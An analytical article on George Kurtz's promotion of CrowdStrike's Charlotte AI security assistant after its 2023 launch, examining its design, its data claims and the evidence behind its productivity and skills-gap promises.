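# George Kurtz and the 2023 launch of CrowdStrike's Charlotte AI

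## What did CrowdStrike launch in 2023, and what part did Kurtz play?

Charlotte AI is a software assistant for security analysts, the people who watch an organisation's computer systems for attacks. The American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike announced it on 30 May 2023 as part of Falcon, the security platform it sells to businesses and public bodies. Users type questions in everyday language, and the assistant answers from the data Falcon has collected. It runs on large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that can answer questions and write prose or code. LLMs are a form of generative AI, which produces new text, images or code and drew wide public attention after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. George Kurtz, CrowdStrike's co-founder and chief executive, promoted Charlotte AI to investors and customers through the rest of 2023.

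### Kurtz, CrowdStrike and Falcon

Kurtz had worked in computer security for more than 29 years by October 2022, according to the introduction to his interview in Goldman Sachs' *Talks at GS* (2022), and was known partly for his best-selling book on network attacks, *Hacking Exposed*. He founded CrowdStrike in 2011. In CrowdStrike's blog post *Welcome to Fal.Con 2023* (2023), he recalled that the industry was then trying to stop malware, or malicious software. He thought the harder problem was human intruders, who leave far fewer signs. Finding them required collecting huge amounts of data and having machines search it.

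To use CrowdStrike's Falcon platform, a customer installs a small program, the agent, on each laptop or server. The agent sends telemetry, a stream of recorded events such as programs started and logins made, to CrowdStrike's cloud, where software looks for signs of an attack and can act to stop it. Customers buy the platform in modules, such as one for protecting user accounts and another for cloud systems. CrowdStrike's *Investor Briefing* (2023) reports 23,019 subscription customers at the end of January 2023 and yearly revenue of $2.24 billion.

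Many of the people who use Falcon work in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches for attacks and responds to them. SOCs commonly rank their staff in tiers. Tier 1 analysts are juniors who triage alerts, deciding whether each one is a real threat and how urgent it is. Tier 3 analysts are seniors who hunt for hidden attackers and take the hardest cases. Employers say they cannot find enough trained people at any level, a shortage the industry calls the skills gap. Some customers therefore pay for managed detection and response (MDR), in which the vendor's own staff monitor and defend the customer's systems. CrowdStrike sells this service as Falcon Complete.

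### From Security Copilot to Charlotte AI

In early 2023, Kurtz was still talking about an older kind of AI, the machine-learning models that Falcon uses to detect malicious activity. On the company's 7 March earnings call, transcribed in AllMind AI's *CRWD Q4 2023 Earnings Call*, he said AI had become a "new topic of the day" but was nothing new to CrowdStrike. When Hamza Fodderwala, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked how the company was preparing for the growing threat around AI, Kurtz talked about CrowdStrike's record and its data and did not mention generative AI.

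Three weeks later, on 28 March, CrowdStrike's competitor Microsoft (2023) announced Security Copilot, a generative AI assistant for security staff, and presented it partly as a response to some 3.4 million unfilled security jobs. CrowdStrike held its online investor briefing on 4 April. Kurtz's slides included the phrases "CrowdStrike's AI Revolution" and "AI-powered SOC", and a long attack on Microsoft's security products, but had nothing on generative AI or Charlotte.

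Some accounts wrongly place the launch of Charlotte AI at RSA Conference, the security industry's large annual meeting in San Francisco, and are off by about five weeks. The conference ran from 24 to 27 April, according to the venue's event page (Moscone Center, *RSA Conference 2023*). The mistake is easy to make because two of CrowdStrike's rivals did announce generative AI products there on the opening day. Google Cloud (2023) introduced Security AI Workbench, a platform that runs on an LLM specialised for security work. SentinelOne, which competes directly with CrowdStrike in protecting laptops and servers, showed a threat-hunting tool with generative AI. Only a limited group of customers could use it at first, according to SiliconANGLE's *SentinelOne integrates generative AI in its cyberthreat detection platform* (2023).

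Kurtz gave a keynote at RSAC 2023 with Michael Sentonas, CrowdStrike's president, about attackers who don't use malware. In remarks reported in CRN's *5 Big Statements From Cybersecurity Leaders At RSAC 2023* (2023), Kurtz described intruders who "live off the land". They keep their access to a network by using the same administrative and remote-support tools as its IT staff, and so blend in. He said that "pass the hash", in which an attacker logs in with the scrambled form of a password instead of the password itself, still worked well. He believed he had been the first to demonstrate the technique in public, in 1999. Sentonas added that 71 per cent of the incidents CrowdStrike investigated in 2022 involved no malware.

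CRN called generative AI the unofficial theme of the conference and quoted speakers from Microsoft and Cisco at length on the subject. Its excerpts from the CrowdStrike keynote don't mention generative AI, though it may have come up in passing elsewhere in the talk. Kurtz's own recollection also suggests that it wasn't his focus. He told investors in May that his many conversations with customers at the conference had been about consolidation, meaning the replacement of several vendors' products with one. Sentonas did discuss generative AI that week, in an interview published on 5 May as SiliconANGLE's *Analyzing the threat of adversarial AI in the wake of ChatGPT's explosion* (2023). He worried that attackers would use it to produce constantly changing malware that evades older defences. He also said that natural-language searches could make threat hunting easier in CrowdStrike's products,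 which is close to a description of Charlotte AI, launched a month later.

CrowdStrike (2023) announced Charlotte AI on Tuesday 30 May, nine weeks after Microsoft's announcement. In Aragon Research's *Charlotte AI* (2023), the industry analyst Craig Kennedy described the company as joining a race that Microsoft had begun. The product was in private preview, available only to selected customers. The press release listed three uses. People outside the security team, up to senior executives, could ask simple questions about risk. Junior analysts could operate Falcon more like experienced ones, and experts could hand over repetitive work such as gathering data. The only executive the release quoted was Sentonas.

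The next day, 31 May, Kurtz opened the earnings call with AI and closed it by telling investors that Charlotte AI had brought cybersecurity into a new era. On 1 June he called generative AI an "arms race" on the American business channel CNBC, as NBC Chicago's *CrowdStrike CEO Calls Generative A.I. an 'Arms Race'* reported. On 19 September he gave an hour-long keynote at Fal.Con, CrowdStrike's own conference in Las Vegas, and published the blog post, which put attendance at more than 4,500 customers and partners.

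An interviewer at Fal.Con asked Kurtz whether the demonstration on stage had been genuine. Kurtz replied that what the company had shown already existed and was delivering value, according to SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike CEO George Kurtz on transforming cybersecurity with AI* (2023). That may well have been true for the customers who had Charlotte AI, but most did not, because it was still in private preview. It became generally available, meaning any customer could buy it, on 20 February 2024, almost nine months after the announcement. This time the press release included a statement from Kurtz (CrowdStrike, 2024).

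Kurtz said nothing about generative AI in March and April, then led with it at the end of May. Microsoft may have forced the change. But Kurtz also said at Fal.Con that CrowdStrike had started to focus on LLMs "over a year ago", which would put the beginning before ChatGPT. These could both be true, since a company can work on something for months and still time its announcement in response to rivals.

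### Why Kurtz said defenders needed it

Kurtz's case for Charlotte AI starts with how large language models (LLMs) help attackers. He made it most fully on the 31 May earnings call (Insider Monkey, *CrowdStrike Holdings, Inc. (NASDAQ:CRWD) Q1 2024 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2023). Few people have the skill to carry out sophisticated attacks, but Kurtz expected LLMs to let less advanced attackers run campaigns of a quality that once required a government's hackers. Joel Fishbein, a financial analyst at Truist Securities, asked whether he had seen any new threats that came from these models. Kurtz named no incident, but said it was becoming very easy even for a novice to match a nation state at creating exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and phishing emails, which trick people into giving up access.

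CRN's *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2023* (2023) reports an example he gave in September of how attackers could use generative AI. On "Patch Tuesday" each month, Microsoft releases fixes for flaws in its software. Very few people can work out a flaw by studying its fix, but Kurtz described generative AI downloading the patch, taking the code apart, finding the flaw and writing an exploit for it. The attacker could then sell the exploit in a toolkit or deliver it by phishing, and every customer who had not yet installed the patch would be a target. Kurtz said this was "on the horizon", which is easier to defend than his description in May of the novice with a nation state's abilities as something already coming into view.

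In the blog post, Kurtz also predicted that "breakout time", the interval between an intruder's first entry and the move to another machine, would shrink, and that attackers would write malicious code and exploit new flaws faster. He expected more and better attacks, which would leave a SOC working at human speed with less time for each intrusion.

From there he concluded that defenders must use generative AI too. Charlotte AI was CrowdStrike's way of giving it to them, with the promise that a new Tier 1 analyst would get the results of a Tier 3. When Dave Vellante, an industry analyst and interviewer for SiliconANGLE's video channel, asked him at Fal.Con about calls to slow AI down, he gave the argument in its shortest form: "The adversaries are already using it." Defenders, he went on, had to put it in their own arsenal. (CrowdStrike sponsored the segment; SiliconANGLE's disclosure states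 that sponsors have no editorial control.)

That is a good answer to a head of security deciding whether to buy such a tool, since going without it wouldn't stop anyone else from using AI, but it is a weaker answer to someone who wants AI development to slow down. A pause in building stronger models would let defenders keep using the ones they already had, and it would hold back attackers who relied on the same companies' models. Kurtz's own worst case had not yet happened in September 2023, so a slowdown could still have made a difference. His answer is strongest when the attackers are governments that can build their own models regardless of what others agree to, and he did tell CNBC that nation-state adversaries were using generative AI. But those attackers were already skilled. His argument for Charlotte AI was mostly about unskilled attackers, and he offered the least evidence that they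 were using AI.

Defenders should adopt generative AI if they are better off with it than without it. Kurtz went further and promised customers faster results and better security. Because attackers are improving too, that promise holds only if defenders gain at least as much as attackers do. He thought they would because CrowdStrike had years of attack records annotated by its own experts, and he did not think others in the industry could match that data.

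The Patch Tuesday example shows why it isn't safe to assume parity. An attacker with an automated exploit needs only one unpatched machine. An assistant that answers questions can list the unpatched machines in seconds, but somebody still has to test the patch and install it on all of them, and much of that delay doesn't depend on how fast an analyst gets an answer. The April keynote raises another problem for the argument. If a technique from 1999 still gets intruders in, as Kurtz said there, many attackers have little need of AI's sophistication. AI would instead change how many people can carry out the old techniques, and how quickly.

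Kurtz had a commercial interest in the argument and was open about it with investors. On the May call, he said that stronger attackers would increase demand for products like Falcon. When Fodderwala asked how the company would make money from its new AI services, Kurtz said he expected Charlotte AI to lead customers to adopt more Falcon modules, and that a separate price might come later. By September the company planned to charge separately for it, and Kurtz put the price at less than a cup of coffee per month for each protected device. His commercial interest doesn't make his forecast wrong, but he was selling protection against the danger he described, and much of the evidence came from his own company's data.

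Kurtz kept to his forecast in March 2024, again telling CNBC that generative AI gave unskilled criminals advanced techniques, as NBC Los Angeles reported in *CrowdStrike CEO says cybercriminals are leveling up*. In a CNBC interview on 2 December 2026, he said that AI had assisted almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike tracked in the previous month, as Thoelcke (2026) reported in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted*. He called the threat environment probably the worst of his career. He also described a toolkit, developed in China and circulating in some 12,000 versions, that runs on agentic AI, meaning AI that carries out multi-step tasks itself. The attacker types in the name of a company, and the toolkit's agents break into it.

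That toolkit closely matches what Kurtz predicted in 2023 for unskilled attackers. The "almost half" figure is harder to interpret because Thoelcke's article doesn't define "AI-assisted", which could cover both a phishing email tidied up by a chatbot and a break-in run entirely by agents. Neither fact shows whether defenders have gained as much. Kurtz said in the same interview that demand for incident response, the emergency help a company calls in after a breach, was at a high point, and that customers without a standing contract had to wait. He also spoke of "tailwinds" for CrowdStrike, whose quarterly revenue had risen 28 per cent to $1.58 billion.

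## How was Charlotte AI meant to answer questions about Falcon data?

In its launch post, CrowdStrike (2023) suggested questions for each group of users. An executive preparing for a board meeting could ask "Do we have vulnerabilities involving Microsoft Outlook?" A new Tier 1 analyst learning to hunt for threats could ask "Which threat actors target us?" then have Charlotte AI search the company's machines for traces of those attackers. Experts could hand over routine chores and search across the whole company without writing code, using requests such as "Find lateral movement involving Windows hosts."

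Falcon already holds data on the known flaws in a customer's systems, so answering the Outlook question is close to a simple lookup. The lateral movement question is much harder because the evidence may be scattered across thousands of ordinary-looking events.

### From plain language to a query

Lateral movement is when an intruder spreads from one machine to others on the same network. According to MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains a widely used catalogue of attack methods, intruders may install their own remote-access tools to do this, but using legitimate passwords and the network's own tools may be stealthier. Each step then looks like an employee logging in.

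Without an assistant, an analyst would search for those logins in CrowdStrike Query Language (CQL). Each CQL command passes its results to the next, according to CrowdStrike's *Query Language Syntax*. The query below is an illustration, not Charlotte AI's output. Its event and field names come from two CrowdStrike guides, *Analyze User Logon Patterns And Activity* and *The Basics*.

```
#event_simpleName=UserLogon event_platform=Win LogonType=10
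| groupBy([UserName, ClientComputerName, ComputerName],
    function=[count(@timestamp), selectLast([@timestamp])])
```

The first line keeps only Windows logins of type 10, "remote interactive". In these, someone controls a machine's screen from elsewhere, usually through Microsoft's Remote Desktop. The rest groups the logins by user, by the machine they came from and by the machine they reached, then counts the logins in each group and gives the time of the latest. To write this, an analyst has to know what CrowdStrike calls a login event, which field needs a hash sign in front of it, and which number stands for each kind of login.

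The query would return real logins, but it could miss the intruder completely because it searches only for Remote Desktop. Opening a shared folder on another machine creates a "network" login, which is type 3. Splunk, which sells a competing log-search product, begins its hunt for lateral movement with type 3 logins from rare or unusual machines and users. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre run by MITRE, links attacks on a single Windows flaw to Remote Desktop, but also to administrative file shares and Windows Remote Management, which the query would not cover.

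Type 3 logins happen all day on a healthy network, so if they are added, somebody has to pick out the strange ones. The phrase "involving Windows hosts" is also ambiguous. The filter above keeps only logins recorded on Windows machines, so it would exclude an intruder's move from a Windows laptop to a Linux server. The question also gives no time period, so the software has to set one.

CrowdStrike's *Deploying the Droids* (2024) sets out how Charlotte AI gets from question to answer. CrowdStrike published it in April 2024, after general availability, so the 2023 preview may have worked differently. The system has more than a dozen "AI agents", each a model with surrounding code that performs one kind of task. They work in this order:

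1. Some agents interpret the question in the context of the conversation and pick out the things it refers to, such as attackers, vulnerabilities or features of a machine. In this example, that would presumably include "Windows".
2. A router agent assigns the request to one or more other agents.
3. If the answer is available through Falcon's programming interfaces (APIs), an agent plans the requests for it. If not, the router can call on agents with other skills, such as writing a CQL query.
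4. A runtime agent carries out the API requests, and a validation agent checks whether the information is complete. It may warn the user if it isn't.
5. A final agent arranges the answer and writes a summary.

CrowdStrike doesn't disclose which route the lateral movement question would take at step 3. An API request might fetch the alerts that Falcon has already labelled as lateral movement, while a CQL query might search the raw logins, including those that set off no alert. Either result would look reasonable, but a list of existing alerts leaves out the intruders Falcon hasn't noticed, who are the ones a threat hunter is looking for.

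The validation agent also checks that an answer is the type of result the user expects and that it is based on Falcon data. My example table of Remote Desktop logins would pass both checks.

 

CrowdStrike doesn't explain how the agent judges completeness, so it is unclear whether the completeness check would catch the missing logins. CrowdStrike's 2024 data sheet promises that users can trace every answer to its sources and see the exact parameters behind it. An expert who saw "LogonType=10" among those parameters would probably notice the gap, but a new Tier 1 analyst, who gains the most from not having to write the query, is the least likely to notice it.

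Plain language can help experts too. In the data sheet, Jason Waits, head of security at the software company Inductive Automation, recalled people freezing during an incident and forgetting how to write a query, though they could still recognise a bad one.

### The data and the models

On the May 2023 earnings call, Kurtz said he expected LLMs to become commodities, products so alike that buyers hardly care who made them. The data used to train them would not, and he called CrowdStrike's data a competitive "moat". The launch post names three sources:

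- **Threat intelligence:** research on more than 200 adversaries, with millions of findings about their motives and methods.
- **Telemetry:** trillions of security events, along with data on customers' devices, accounts, vulnerabilities and security policies.
- **Records of its own staff's work:** hundreds of thousands of messages in which threat hunters described attacks to customers, tens of thousands of incidents handled by Falcon Complete, and thousands of consulting engagements.

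CrowdStrike considered the staff records the most critical, partly because accurate written explanations would help an LLM imitate a real analyst.

Data can improve an assistant through training, which changes the model, or through retrieval, which gives the model relevant records when someone asks a question. Kurtz talked mostly about training, but retrieval matters more for many of the sample questions. However much a model is trained on other companies' breaches, it needs a customer's own records to determine whether that customer has a vulnerable copy of Outlook. Charlotte AI used both methods, according to the 2024 data sheet, which describes models fine-tuned (given extra training) for security tasks and answers drawn from real-time telemetry.

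Whichever vendor's software the customer has installed has the retrieval advantage. Microsoft can look up the same facts for a company that uses Microsoft's security agent. This helps every vendor keep its customers, but it doesn't make CrowdStrike's data better than anyone else's. Constellation Research's *CrowdStrike launches Charlotte AI, generative AI to uplevel, democratize cybersecurity analysis* (2023) made a similarly general point on launch day, that companies with rich data sets can use LLMs for competitive advantage.

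CrowdStrike's claim to be the only vendor that combined all three sources looks too strong. Google had its own security telemetry, and in 2022 it had bought Mandiant, a company known for investigating breaches and tracking attackers. CrowdStrike may still have had more records, or better ones, but the launch post does not compare them with a rival's.

The staff records are the best part of Kurtz's case. They come from years of skilled work, and an incident record pairs an alert with an expert's decision about it, which is what a model needs to learn triage. Running the same model on the same alerts with and without the records would measure their value, but neither the launch post nor *Deploying the Droids* reports such a test.

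Gregg Moskowitz, a financial analyst at Mizuho, asked on the call whether CrowdStrike might build its own LLMs on top of open-source ones. According to Insider Monkey's transcript, Kurtz replied that CrowdStrike would use existing LLMs and switch between them depending on the task, much as companies use different cloud providers, and that it might build some too. The plan to use existing LLMs fits an announcement made with Amazon Web Services the same day. CrowdStrike was using Amazon Bedrock, a service for renting AI models from Amazon and several start-ups, to "accelerate development" of Charlotte AI (CrowdStrike, 2023). The announcement does not specify which models it used or how much of the finished product would depend on Bedrock.

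Kurtz also told Moskowitz that LLMs "have to be trained or you get hallucinations", meaning confident false answers. Good training can make these rarer, but a model can still misreport a correct record it has just retrieved. In addition to training, CrowdStrike's engineers put the validation agent between the models and the user. *Deploying the Droids* warns that inaccurate information could contribute to a major breach. The incomplete login table is a different kind of failure because all of its rows are correct.

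The part of Kurtz's claim that treated AI models as a commodity has held up less well. CrowdStrike did make its models interchangeable, but it wanted several because they differed in speed, accuracy and risk. By September 2026 Kurtz was arguing that the choice of model could decide whether attackers or defenders won. Alspach (2026), in *George Kurtz's 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*, reports his account of a break-in by OpenAI models at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When the defenders asked an AI model for help with the forensics, it refused because of its safeguards. Kurtz concluded that the attackers had frontier AI, the most capable kind, and the defenders did not. Giving the defenders more security data would not have prevented that refusal.

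CrowdStrike used the same conference to introduce SafeMind, a set of security models created with Nvidia. Kurtz said SafeMind was 52 per cent better than the best frontier model at identifying vulnerabilities and other issues in the company's own test, and 98 per cent cheaper, according to SiliconANGLE's *CEO George Kurtz says the AI control plane is CrowdStrike's next security frontier* (2026). These results could reflect the value of specialised training data, but SafeMind also includes new software for running the models, and the figures don't separate the two effects.

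### From chess and driving to the agentic SOC

The launch post compares chess with driving to argue that human experts remain necessary. AI became good at chess because the rules are fixed and the data captures everything that happens in a game. Driving is harder because people break the rules and behave unpredictably. CrowdStrike likened hacking to driving because attackers constantly change their tactics. Its experts would work out each new tactic, and their findings would go into the training data.

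This is a better argument for keeping people who can recognise a new kind of attack than for having them handle every familiar alert, and CrowdStrike began to automate that routine work in 2025. Detection Triage, released that February, sorts alerts without being prompted. In April, CrowdStrike (2025) announced Agentic Response, which generates and answers the questions an experienced analyst would raise and maps lateral movement in the process, so a novice no longer has to know to ask about it. The company also introduced workflows in which an LLM can determine, under the customer's policies, whether to isolate a device.

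AgentWorks, which lets customers build their own agents without writing code, followed in September 2025. Customers could still ask questions in plain language, as CrowdStrike's 2025 data sheet shows, but this was now one feature among many. By September 2026 Charlotte AI could send several agents to investigate laptops, user accounts and cloud systems in parallel, with a shared memory. CrowdStrike (2026) explained that agents working in isolation have only partial information and reach incorrect or late verdicts. Incomplete queries cause the same problem, but the stakes are higher when an agent's verdict can trigger a response.

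Kurtz's use of the driving comparison changed along with the product. In *The Dawn of the Agentic SOC*, he applied the car industry's five levels of autonomy to security and placed most SOCs at level one or two. According to theCUBE Research's summary, AI triages alerts under human supervision at level three, and at level five it handles everything from detection to reporting around the clock. Tech Observer reported that he imagined analysts supervising a fleet of agents, much as one operator can oversee several self-driving cars. In September 2026 he told SiliconANGLE that he wanted to reach the point where "the car drives itself", though a human might still have to be involved when something was "really critical".

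CrowdStrike first used driving as an example of what AI struggles with, and later as a model for the future of the SOC. The two uses conflict less than they seem to, because the 2023 post called for experts to teach the system but didn't require them to approve each action. Self-driving taxis such as Waymo's, which Kurtz mentioned in 2025 according to SiliconANGLE (2025), also show that AI can cope with a lot of unpredictable human behaviour. But other drivers rarely try to make a taxi crash, while attackers study a defence to defeat it. Kurtz's main argument in 2026 was that defenders must act as fast as their attackers. That is a strong reason to automate routine work, but it doesn't show that the software will recognise a new trick.

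Charlotte AI's default settings are more cautious than Kurtz's goal. According to CrowdStrike's *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, Charlotte AI takes no automated response actions by default, and its prebuilt agents only provide information, summaries and recommendations until an authorised member of the customer's security team configures them to do more. Customers can then set each agent's level of autonomy, from requiring human approval of its actions to what CrowdStrike calls "fully autonomous execution".

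## What did Kurtz claim about productivity and the skills gap, and what supports it?

Kurtz made three claims in 2023 about what Charlotte AI would do for its users. On the 31 May earnings call, transcribed by Insider Monkey, he said that "a newly minted Tier-1 analyst" would "yield the results of an advanced Tier-3 analyst". In his keynote on 19 September, he talked about making security analysts "two or three times more productive", according to CRN. In a CrowdStrike blog post published the same day, he wrote that Charlotte's workflows "promise to turn an 8-hour day of activity into 8 minutes".

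All three claims were forecasts about a product that most customers could not yet use. The productivity figure was deliberate, since VentureBeat (2023) quoted Raj Rajamani, CrowdStrike's chief product officer, using the same words. VentureBeat also reported that Kurtz had visited customers' SOCs during development to see what analysts dealt with, but it gave no measurement to support the figure.

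In May, Kurtz promised that a junior analyst would get the results of a senior one. By September he was asking how to "make that person a Tier 3 analyst" and teach new skills on the job. This is a much bigger promise, because a junior analyst could get a senior analyst's results by relying on the tool without learning the skills.

### Eight minutes and "two or three times"

Doing eight hours of work in eight minutes is a 60-fold gain, far more than the claimed doubling or tripling of productivity. The 60-fold gain applies to particular tasks, and the doubling or tripling to everything an analyst does. Kurtz's examples of those tasks were reading intelligence reports, filtering data and chasing down vulnerabilities.

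If those tasks fill a share *p* of an analyst's working time and nothing else gets faster, total output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/60). The tasks must fill about 51 per cent of working time for output to double, and about 68 per cent for it to triple. If they fill only 25 per cent, output rises by about a third, and finishing them instantly would barely increase that gain.

So both claims can be true of the same analyst only if that analyst spends at least half the day on work that the software can almost eliminate. A Tier 1 analyst might. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes 14 months of fieldwork in a university SOC, where two of the researchers worked shifts as Tier 1 analysts. Analysts spent much of a shift copying values from one browser tab to the next and waiting, and a small fraction of it deciding whether an alert was a real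 intrusion. The 60-fold figure is harder to believe, because someone still has to read and check the answer.

### CrowdStrike's own figures

When Charlotte AI went on general sale in February 2024, CrowdStrike reported that early adopters said they could answer questions about their security 75 per cent faster, write queries 57 per cent faster and hunt for attackers 52 per cent more efficiently. CrowdStrike's 2024 data sheet adds an average saving of two hours a day and attributes it to a survey of early adopters, but doesn't give the sample size or the wording of the questions.

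Saving two hours in an eight-hour day means doing eight hours' work in six, which multiplies hourly output by 1.33. Doubling it would require saving four hours, and tripling it five hours and 20 minutes. The best figure for a task, "75 per cent faster", is also well short of the sixtyfold gain Kurtz promised. Even if it means the task takes a quarter of the time, the gain is fourfold.

These are customers' own estimates, and people can be poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, asked novices using Microsoft's assistant how much time it had saved. They said 38 minutes on average, but the group without the assistant finished only five minutes later. Many in that second group gave up early, so the true saving was probably larger than five minutes. Still, a satisfied early adopter's estimate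 is more likely to be too high than too low.

CrowdStrike next published figures in February 2025, when it released Detection Triage, the feature that sorts alerts without a prompt. CrowdStrike (2025) claimed that it had "over 98% accuracy" and saved more than 40 hours of manual work a week. Two footnotes explain these figures.

CrowdStrike calculated the 40 hours by multiplying the average number of alerts Charlotte AI triaged by five minutes, the Falcon Complete team's estimate of how long a person takes to triage one. Forty hours a week at that rate is about 480 alerts. The calculation assumes that people would otherwise have examined every alert and that nobody spends time checking the software's decisions. If an analyst spent one minute checking each decision, the saving would fall by eight hours. The remaining 32 hours would still be useful to a small team, but they would not double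 the output of a large one.

"Accuracy" here means that Charlotte AI made the same decision as Falcon Complete's staff. Their skill makes them a sensible benchmark, but CrowdStrike also trained the system on their decisions. It may therefore have learned their mistakes, and repeating one would count as accurate.

Agreement is also weak evidence because most alerts are false alarms. If 20 of 1,000 alerts were real attacks, a program that dismissed all 1,000 would agree with the experts 980 times, or 98 per cent of the time, and miss every attack. This example is hypothetical, and Detection Triage may catch nearly all real attacks, but a buyer can't determine that from a single agreement figure.

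Other researchers report the two kinds of error separately. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of an AI agent for investigating incidents, the agent caught 97.1 per cent of real attacks, missing 14 of 475, and correctly dismissed 73.4 per cent of harmless cases, raising the alarm on 85 of 319. At those rates, it would find 19 of the 20 attacks in the imaginary 1,000 alerts but agree with the experts on only about 74 per cent of the alerts, a much lower score than that of the program that finds no attacks.

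An agent can also dismiss an attack because its search found nothing, and incomplete queries raise this problem for Charlotte AI. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compares six approaches to triage on 1,247 alerts. With the five existing approaches, between 97 and 208 of the 225 attack investigations had at least one empty search result. When an investigation retrieved no records at all, the agent tended to dismiss the attack. With the sixth approach, which the researchers designed themselves, only ten investigations had an empty result.

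After Fal.Con 2026, CrowdStrike was still advertising the 98 per cent figure, along with 70 per cent less manual effort in investigations. That reduction would let an analyst handle more than three times as many investigations, which would fit Kurtz's claim well. The 70 per cent figure is based on what CrowdStrike calls a "customer-reported assessment".

### Trials of competing assistants

The controlled trials and field studies described here show what AI tools similar to Charlotte AI can achieve in SOC work, but they did not test Charlotte AI itself. Microsoft's Security Copilot is the closest of these tools in kind and date to Kurtz's 2023 product.

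Microsoft ran the trial by Edelman and colleagues on its own product, Copilot. The researchers recruited 149 people without security expertise in October 2023 and 147 security professionals that winter, and gave Copilot to a random half of each group. Everyone investigated the same kinds of simulated attack, including one with ransomware. Professionals with Copilot scored 9.74 out of 15 on the multiple-choice questions, compared with 9.07 for those without it, and took 23 per cent less time for the same accuracy. Novices gained much more in accuracy, scoring 9.67 with Copilot and 7.15 without it, and took 26 per cent less time.

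Novices with Copilot therefore outscored professionals without it. I would not rely on this comparison to support Kurtz's Tier 1 claim, because the two groups took part in separate runs, and another result suggests that the runs aren't comparable.

When participants summarized the incident, unaided novices included an average of 5.9 of 15 key facts, while unaided professionals included 4.7. The professionals should have scored higher on a test of expertise. They also had to work without their usual tools.

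Edelman and colleagues also told the trial's participants what to work out. They acknowledge that although Copilot was good at helping people figure something out, they were less sure how well it helped with "figuring out what needs figuring out", which is most of a Tier 3 analyst's job. Microsoft has made a similar claim to Kurtz's, that juniors could take on work once reserved for Tier 3 and 4 staff. It tested this by asking its own SOC analysts to rate Copilot's output. Those ratings measure the output's quality, but not what a junior would do with it.

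Larger gains appear when software decides what people need to look at. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested another Microsoft product on 167 professional analysts, who sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. The figure was 3.1 when the agent was less accurate and the queue held more malicious emails. Both figures exceed Kurtz's "two or three times", but they apply to one narrow task.

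About 83 per cent of the gain came from letting the agent close the emails it judged harmless, so that analysts spent no time on them. The other 17 per cent came from its verdicts and explanations. However, if the agent mistakes an attack for a harmless email and closes it, no analyst reviews it.

Asking people to check the emails the agent has cleared may not help much, and Bono concludes that there is little point in doing so. Bono gave malicious emails a false "not malicious" verdict with a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw the verdict missed 46 per cent of these emails, against 17 per cent for analysts working without the agent. This result is also a reason to want the missed-attack rate for any product that closes alerts, including Detection Triage. Bono works for Microsoft, so it is odd that Microsoft (2026) promotes trials of this agent as "independent".

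Two more trials fall between these results. Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found that administrators with Copilot were about 35 per cent more accurate and took 30 per cent less time. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), a randomized trial with 148 participants, reports that analysts using a product from the start-up Dropzone AI investigated simulated alerts 45 to 61 per cent faster, with 22 to 29 per cent higher accuracy. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Dropzone supported the project but did not influence the findings.

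The best evidence from everyday work comes from a study by Banstola and colleagues, with public funding from the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research. In the last four months of their fieldwork, they gave analysts at the university SOC an assistant that gathered evidence and drafted reports. Six analysts used it on 108 tickets, and the three heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of their time. The comparison is rough because nobody had timed the manual work, so the researchers relied on analysts' memories. One of the three took a median of 20.6 minutes per ticket with the assistant, and estimated that a routine ticket took eight minutes by hand and a complex one 20 to 30.

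The table converts these savings into multipliers, treating "faster" as a reduction in time. Except in CrowdStrike's survey, the multipliers apply only to the tasks tested, not to an analyst's whole job.

| Source | Reported gain | Equivalent multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike's early adopters | 2 hours saved per 8-hour day | 1.33 |
| Edelman and colleagues, professionals | 23% less time | 1.30 |
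| Edelman and colleagues, novices | 26% less time | 1.35 |
| Bono and Xu | 30% less time | 1.4 |
| Banstola and colleagues | 30–50% less time | 1.4–2.0 |
| Cloud Security Alliance | 45–61% faster | 1.8–2.6 |
| Bono | More malicious emails found per minute | 3.1–6.5 |

In 2023 Kurtz was presenting an assistant that answers questions, and the best-supported productivity gain for that kind of tool is about a third. His claim of two or three times looks reachable for some tasks once agents investigate or close alerts themselves.

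An assistant's effect on productivity also depends on how often people use it. Banstola and colleagues cite a study by Singh and colleagues in which 45 SOC analysts sent 3,090 queries to LLMs over ten months, mostly to interpret technical data or improve their writing. That averages about seven queries per analyst per month, so each query would have to save a very large amount of work to triple an analyst's output.

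### The skills gap

In the launch release, CrowdStrike listed "closing the cybersecurity skills gap" among the problems Charlotte AI could address. An assistant might do this by improving novices' work, by teaching them, or by letting employers manage with fewer people, and each would need its own evidence.

Edelman and colleagues' trial is good evidence that an assistant can improve a novice's work on well-defined tasks, but it is less clear that novices can use one safely. Banstola and colleagues gave access only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered experienced, to reduce the risk of missed errors. Those analysts kept at least some of the assistant's text in 91 per cent of reports, but its verdict in only 67 per cent. They often had context that the assistant lacked. For example, its verdict was uncertain for a series of alerts about a type of network tunnel, but the analysts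 knew that students at the university routinely set these up. A new Tier 1 analyst might not know this.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) found the same concern among practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, for which they interviewed 25 people who worked in or ran SOCs at 17 organisations. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot an LLM's errors. If they are right, the juniors who are supposed to benefit most from Charlotte AI could not reliably catch its mistakes.

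Researchers have barely tested whether assistants teach their users anything. A fair test would let new analysts use one for several months, then take it away and compare them with colleagues who had never had it. None of the trials above did this. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) reports that administrators worked 43 per cent faster with a Microsoft agent, but its researchers did not measure long-term learning or over-reliance.

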